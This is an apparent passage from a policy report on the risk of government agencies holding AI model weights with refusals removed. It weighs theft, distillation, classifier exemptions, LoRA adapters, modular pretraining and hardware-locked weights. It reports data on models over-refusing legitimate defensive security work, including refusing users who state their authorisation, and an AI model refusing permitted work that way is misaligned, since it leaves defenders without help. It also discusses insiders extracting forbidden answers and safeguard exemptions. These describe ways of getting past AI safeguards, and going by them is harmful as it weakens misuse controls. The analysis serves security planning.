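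Distillation does not reliably copy refusals, because whoever trains the new model can leave them out of the training examples. But the original model declines to answer some dangerous questions and its developer's classifiers block others, so a distiller gets few good answers on nerve agents or pathogens. The new model may refuse very little and still have learned nothing about these subjects from the original, whereas stolen weights would include that knowledge.

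A helpful-only model would be a much better source for distillation. An insider at an agency could ask it thousands of forbidden questions and take away the answers, even if the weights stayed with the developer. Limits on outgoing data would do little to stop this. A billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, or 1/250 of a one-terabyte model, so a limit that made the weights take a year to steal would hold up the text for only a day and a half. Generating that much text would take longer than copying it out, and monitoring might catch it.

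### Stolen know-how

A rival can also steal the methods for building models. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They include ways of arranging the network, preparing data, training the model and running it efficiently. Some need tens of thousands of lines of code, but an employee could reveal others in a few sentences at a party.

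Stolen weights work immediately, without further research, but they are only one model. A better training method can improve every model a rival builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. A company that stole this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a ready-made model, but it could have made each of its own models more useful.

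Know-how can lose its value too, because other researchers may discover the same thing or find something better. The advantage from an insight can last from weeks to years. A thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use an insight gains little from it directly, but could sell it to someone who has all three.

A rival that uses stolen know-how to train its own model can choose how much safety training to give it, and so whether it refuses requests. An agency's choice between ordinary and helpful-only weights therefore matters less if the know-how is stolen by a state that can train frontier models. Stolen know-how doesn't help a criminal group that can't train them.

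### Memory and chips for a stolen model

Developers seldom publish the sizes of closed models, so the largest open-weight models are the best guide. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Allowing a quarter more for this brings the total to 1.75 terabytes, which would fill 22 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Servers commonly hold eight such chips, so a thief would need three servers to run the model. At one byte per weight, the total rises to 3.5 terabytes, or 44 chips in six servers.

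Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, the 24 chips in three servers would cost about $52,000 a month. Almost any state could afford that, and so could many companies, universities and large criminal groups. A thief who rents chips has to put the stolen file on machines whose owner might notice it, and a thief who buys them may face export controls. A hobbyist with a gaming computer could not run the model at a useful speed.

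Three servers might be enough to look for software flaws or advise a small team of weapon-makers, but not to translate everything an intelligence service intercepts or to run thousands of AI agents for a laboratory. Running a hundred copies of the model would take 2,400 chips, and in 2026 even American intelligence agencies were short of the newest ones.

### States with chips and the falling cost of AI

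One view is that theft mainly helps states that already have many chips. Banerjee argues that a country like Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee also assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy stolen weights. The view that theft mainly helps chip-rich states is convincing for uses that need many copies, such as speeding up AI research, but less so for a cyberattack or a weapons project, where one copy may be enough.

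The opposing view is that falling costs will let many more people use stolen models. Some capable models are already cheap to run. One of AISI's long simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Chips with more memory would also let a thief run the same stolen model on fewer machines.

But falling costs also make it easier to do without the stolen file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for four years, the computing needed would halve six times, to 1/64. Training that costs $500 million today would then cost about $8 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

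By the time a small group can afford to run today's stolen frontier model, it will probably be able to download a smaller open-weight model that is just as capable. The main exception is a model with knowledge that open-weight developers have left out of theirs, such as one that a biodefence laboratory has trained on data about dangerous pathogens. Falling costs would let more people run a stolen copy of that model, and they would still have no free substitute for it.

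## Ways to loosen a model for government users with less risk of spread

The fifth premise of the proliferation argument is that other arrangements give government users most of the benefit of loosened weights with less risk. The same four questions apply to each arrangement: does a file of loosened weights exist, who can copy it, what would a thief get, and who can withdraw it? An arrangement can replace the loosened weights only if it can do the agency's work, so this section starts with what an agency gains by holding the file itself.

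### The case for holding the weights

Some military users have no reliable outside connection. A submarine on patrol can't send prompts to a data centre, a brigade under radio jamming may lose its connection, and a weapons laboratory isolates its network on purpose. In all these places the model has to run on local machines.

Prompts can also be secret themselves. Several questions about one port's cranes and fuel tanks suggest which port someone plans to attack. A vendor that monitors for misuse needs to see some of that traffic, and it wants to see more when the model refuses less. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 retrained to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for "no-visibility uses", such as accounts whose data it does not retain. An intelligence agency would give a developer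 less visibility than almost any other customer.

Another reason to hold a local copy is to keep the model available in war. The defence department fears that a vendor could block its use of the model, but a local copy would also keep working if an enemy cut the cables to a cloud region.

Finally, refusals can block legitimate missions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4.2% of the veterans' questions that FitzGerald and colleagues used, and the highest rate among public models was DeepSeek R1's 66.7%. These figures overstate how often models refuse everyday work, because the questions were meant to draw refusals.

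*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 real prompts from students defending live networks against professional attackers in an American college competition. Three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help 12.2% of the time overall, but 34.3% of the time for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening systems against attack. An AI agent handling an intrusion at night may fail if its request is refused, whereas a student can rephrase and try again.

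Together these needs make a strong case, but they call for different things. Working offline, keeping secrets from the vendor and staying available in war are reasons to hold weights, but ordinary weights would meet those needs. Refusals are a reason to loosen a model, but its developer could host the loosened version. An agency needs its own loosened copy only if it has both problems, as might a cyber unit working on an air-gapped network with a model that keeps refusing its requests.

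### Permissions on an ordinary model

Giving a model permission in its context does not create a separate set of loosened weights. Administrators can copy only the ordinary weights, and anyone who steals them gets a model that still has its safety training. Whoever runs the model can also withdraw the permission.

It is less certain whether a permission works. In the competition data, the models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorisation, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned it more often when asking for something risky. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests without the authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be luck, since a model may answer on a second try what it refused on the first, but there is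 no sign that the claims helped. The models may have learned that people who announce their credentials are often trying to trick them.

This is a problem for permissions that rely on the user's word. A system prompt written by the agency should carry more weight, and newer models may handle it better. An agency could easily test this by asking an ordinary model the veterans' questions with and without such a permission. If the permission raised the answer rate from 5% to 90%, the agency would have little reason to retrain the model.

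An agency can also choose a different ordinary model. Unaltered, Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered 54.3% of the veterans' questions, not far below the 69.5% that EdgeRunner's own model answered after the company altered its weights. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% with its reasoning mode off and only 16.6% with it on. If both modes use the same weights, that setting alone changed the rate by more than 40 percentage points. However, the model that refuses least may not be the most capable, so an agency that chooses it may give up some capability.

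### Exemptions from external safeguards

Developers already offer some users exemptions from their classifiers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme in which verified security workers get fewer classifier refusals on the ordinary GPT-5.5 model. In OpenAI's example, the default service blocks or declines a request for working exploit code for a published software flaw, but a verified user gets the code. The classifiers still block requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

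Such an exemption adds nothing to what a thief would get, and whoever runs the classifiers can end it at once.

How much an exemption from external safeguards helps depends on how many answers those safeguards block. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% of the veterans' questions and returned a blank for 12.8%, probably because of external safeguards. If lifting those safeguards turned every blank into an answer, the model would answer 59.4%. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions but returned no blanks, so lifting a filter that produces blanks would not have helped.

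### A loosened model that stays with its developer

OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it trained mainly to be more permissive, for work that verified users still can't do with the ordinary model. When asked to run an exploit against a live target, the ordinary model declined even for a verified user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and tested it on a practice server. In May 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber was in limited preview, with stronger checks on users and closer monitoring.

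This approach creates a file of loosened model weights. Staff at the developer and at any company that owns the servers can copy it, and a thief would get everything the retraining made available. The developer can withdraw the model.

Serving a helpful-only model to customers can add risk even if the developer already keeps a copy for testing. The test copy can stay on a few isolated machines, but serving customers requires putting the model on machines that take requests from outside, and usually on more of them.

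For most security work, OpenAI recommends its ordinary model with an exemption, and says this handles the vast majority of legitimate defensive tasks. The company is describing its own product, but it has little reason to undersell the more specialised one. This is fairly good evidence for the fifth premise as it applies to defence against hacking on a connected network.

A model hosted by its developer is no use where there is no reliable connection, such as on a submarine, and the developer controls whether the service continues. The developer can serve classified users only if it has its own servers cleared for classified work. Otherwise the loosened model's weights have to go into a contractor's cloud, as they presumably would under a cloud-only agreement like OpenAI's with the defence department, and the contractor then holds a copy too.

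### Adapters kept apart from the base model

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to their output. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes the usual form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67,108,864 numbers, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices. The first has 16 rows and 8,192 columns and reduces the layer's 8,192 inputs to 16 numbers. The second has 8,192 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 numbers back to 8,192. The computer adds the result to the original matrix's output.

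adapter size = (16 × 8,192) + (8,192 × 16) = 262,144 numbers

That is 1/256 of the original, or about 0.4%. At one byte per weight, adapters of this proportion across a whole model of one trillion weights would take up 3.9 gigabytes, in addition to the one terabyte for the base model.

Because the adapter is small, an agency could practically store it apart from the ordinary weights. The agency would keep the weights on its servers and give the adapter to another office, which would load it for approved sessions and clear it from memory when they ended. An administrator who copied only the weights would get a model that still refused, and someone who copied only the adapter would lack the model it modifies. The separation ends if an engineer merges the two for speed, because multiplying the adapter's thin matrices together and adding the product to the original weights produces a full-size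 file of the loosened model. Both parts are also in the same chips' memory while a session is running.

But an adapter is much easier to leak than a full model, because limits on outgoing data like Anthropic's do little to protect such a small file. A limit of 250 kilobits per second would delay theft of the one-terabyte base by about a year, but theft of the adapter by only about a day and a half. The adapter would also fit on a phone. Its holders should guard it as they would an encryption key, and be especially careful if the base is open-weight or held at many sites, because a thief may already have the base.

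An adapter might have some value without the base model it was trained on. *Command-V* (2025) trained an adapter to help a small Llama model resist jailbreaks, then transferred the effect to a larger Llama model. The share of attacks that succeeded against the larger model fell from 36.85% to 20.40%. The same method might transfer the effect of an adapter that removes refusals. But it compares activity inside the two models, so a thief would probably have to be able to run the original model as well. The risk therefore seems small for a closed model whose weights are still secure.

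An agency may also create a loosening adapter by accident. *You Snooze, You Lose* cites earlier findings that training an adapter on a specialist subject can stop the combined model from refusing requests. An adapter built for aircraft maintenance may therefore need the same protection as one built to remove refusals.

LoRA adapters are in everyday use, so keeping one in separate custody from the ordinary weights needs little new technology, but it does require an organisation that never merges the files for convenience. If the adapter only removes refusals, separate custody improves security only modestly, because a capable thief with the ordinary weights could train a similar adapter.

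Making part of a model removable would protect more if that part held knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with extra modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. During training, text on each subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the shared weights. After a module was deleted, the model was about as bad at the subject as one that had never seen the text, and a small amount of retraining did not restore the ability.

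A developer could in principle give most agencies a base model with no virology module and give the module only to a biodefence laboratory. A thief who stole the base would then get neither the virology knowledge nor the permission to use it. In the 800-million-weight version, each module was about 6% of the model's size. At that proportion, the module for a one-terabyte model would be about 60 gigabytes and take about three weeks to leak through the same slow connection.

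This is the software-only technique furthest from use. Roland and colleagues tested it on models with up to 5 billion weights and measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could do. They don't know whether later safety training would blur the separation, and they expect that a thief with much more data could recover part of the missing ability.

### Weights locked to particular hardware

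Locking the weights to approved machines would let an agency run a model that its own staff could not usefully copy. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three degrees of locking. A developer can encrypt the file so that only chips running verified software can decrypt it. The developer can also tie the model to tiny physical differences in one chip, so that the weights work properly only on that chip. Finally, a manufacturer can build the weights permanently into the silicon, though replacing the model would then presumably mean replacing the chip.

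Companies already sell encrypted deployment. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models on customers' premises, with or without an outside connection, on NVIDIA Blackwell systems with confidential computing. Cirrascale, a cloud company, markets the air-gapped version to public-sector customers. In *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says that Google does not own the hardware and that customers get the actual model. According to the article's headline, the model vanishes when someone pulls the plug.

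thenote.app's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, a summary of Google's announcement, describes Google's air-gapped product as authorised for American secret and top secret missions. That doesn't show that any agency runs Gemini on it, or that the model is loosened. But it does weaken the claim that only an unprotected copy can work without a network.

If an agency used this method for a loosened model, its administrators could copy the encrypted file but not run it elsewhere. A thief would need the key or a way to break into the chip. Whoever controlled the keys could withdraw the model, which brings back the conflict over continuity. The developer would have a veto if it had to approve every restart, but not if the agency kept the keys on site. Keys that expire after, say, 90 days would be a compromise, but a unit cut off for longer in wartime would lose its model.

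The technology is only partly mature. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that one of Google's confidential services now fully supported NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, while confidential machines with one type of Blackwell chip were still in preview. Physical attack is also a weakness. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights on small devices, does not cover attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which an enemy who captured a drone could attempt. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests enclosures that would erase weights and keys if someone broke in, but says that adapting them to AI hardware could take substantial work.

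The most ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, which Gekker and colleagues describe as a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside. Confidential computing protects part of a general-purpose machine, where a flaw in any of dozens of components may expose the weights. The module, by contrast, would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, chiefly to run the model. Engineers would write the weights into it once, and no command would read them out.

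Gekker and colleagues want the module to slow the model by less than 10%. They report industry estimates that tamper resistance against leading states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the full module to take several years. They have not settled who should hold the keys. The module also could not stop someone from training a new model on the original model's answers.

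Safety training would also matter more after a theft if the model were in a secure module. A thief could retrain a stolen weights file to remove its refusals, but could only query a stolen module, so a safety-trained model inside it would keep refusing. A helpful-only model would answer anyone who managed to switch the module on. This would give agencies a stronger reason to put safety-trained models in the devices most likely to be captured.

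### A full loosened copy with strict limits

An agency that holds a full loosened copy can still reduce the risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving access to weights only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. An agency could apply the same rule to sites, keeping the weights only at those that need them and removing them when the need ends.

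Deleting a loosened model on schedule requires an inventory of every copy, including backups, drives, merged files and adapters. Each entry would give the file's digital fingerprint, its location, the person responsible and a deletion date. Staff can make deletion more reliable by encrypting the model and all its backups under one key and destroying the key on that date. Every encrypted backup then becomes unreadable, even one missing from the inventory. A copy that an insider made after decryption would still be readable.

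Reducing the number of sites that hold the weights matters most. If each site has a 2% yearly chance of losing its copy, cutting ten sites to two lowers the chance of at least one loss over five years from 64% to 18%. If a new model replaces the old one each year, deletion dates leave that 18% chance unchanged, but a break-in exposes one version instead of five.

All of this is possible today and meets every operational need at the permitted sites. It doesn't change what a thief gets.

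### The arrangements compared

The fifth premise is largely right for connected users. Exemptions and hosted models can remove many refusals, at least in cyber defence, without giving an agency any weights. An agency that needs secrecy or continuity can hold ordinary weights and write its own permissions, though it is unclear how many refusals those permissions would remove.

The case for lower-risk alternatives is weakest for isolated users whose work an ordinary model won't do under any permission. These users need a copy of the loosened model's weights on site. Today the least risky way to provide one is probably to keep an encrypted copy on confidential-computing hardware in one or two guarded buildings, while a separate office holds the keys. For equipment that an enemy might capture, no mature technology combines offline use, few refusals and strong protection of the weights.

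| Arrangement | Does a loosened file exist? | Who can copy it? | What does a thief get? | Who can withdraw it? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context permission | No | Nobody; administrators can copy only ordinary weights | An ordinary model with its safety training | Whoever runs the model | In use; effect on refusals uncertain |
| Exemption from external safeguards | No | Nobody; administrators can copy only ordinary weights | An ordinary model with its safety training | Whoever runs the safeguards | In use |
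| Loosened model hosted by its developer | Yes, at the developer | Staff of the developer or server owner | The full loosened model | The developer | In limited use |
| Separate adapter | Yes, but small and incomplete | The adapter's custodians, and administrators during a session | Little from one part alone; the loosened model from both | The adapter's custodian | Adapters common; separate custody depends on discipline |
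| Hardware-locked loosened weights | Yes, encrypted or sealed | Anyone on site can copy an encrypted file, but not use it elsewhere | Little, without the keys or a way into the chip | Whoever holds the keys | Encryption on sale; secure modules years away |
| Full loosened copy with inventory and deletion dates | Yes, at a few sites | Those sites' administrators | The full loosened model | The agency | Possible now |
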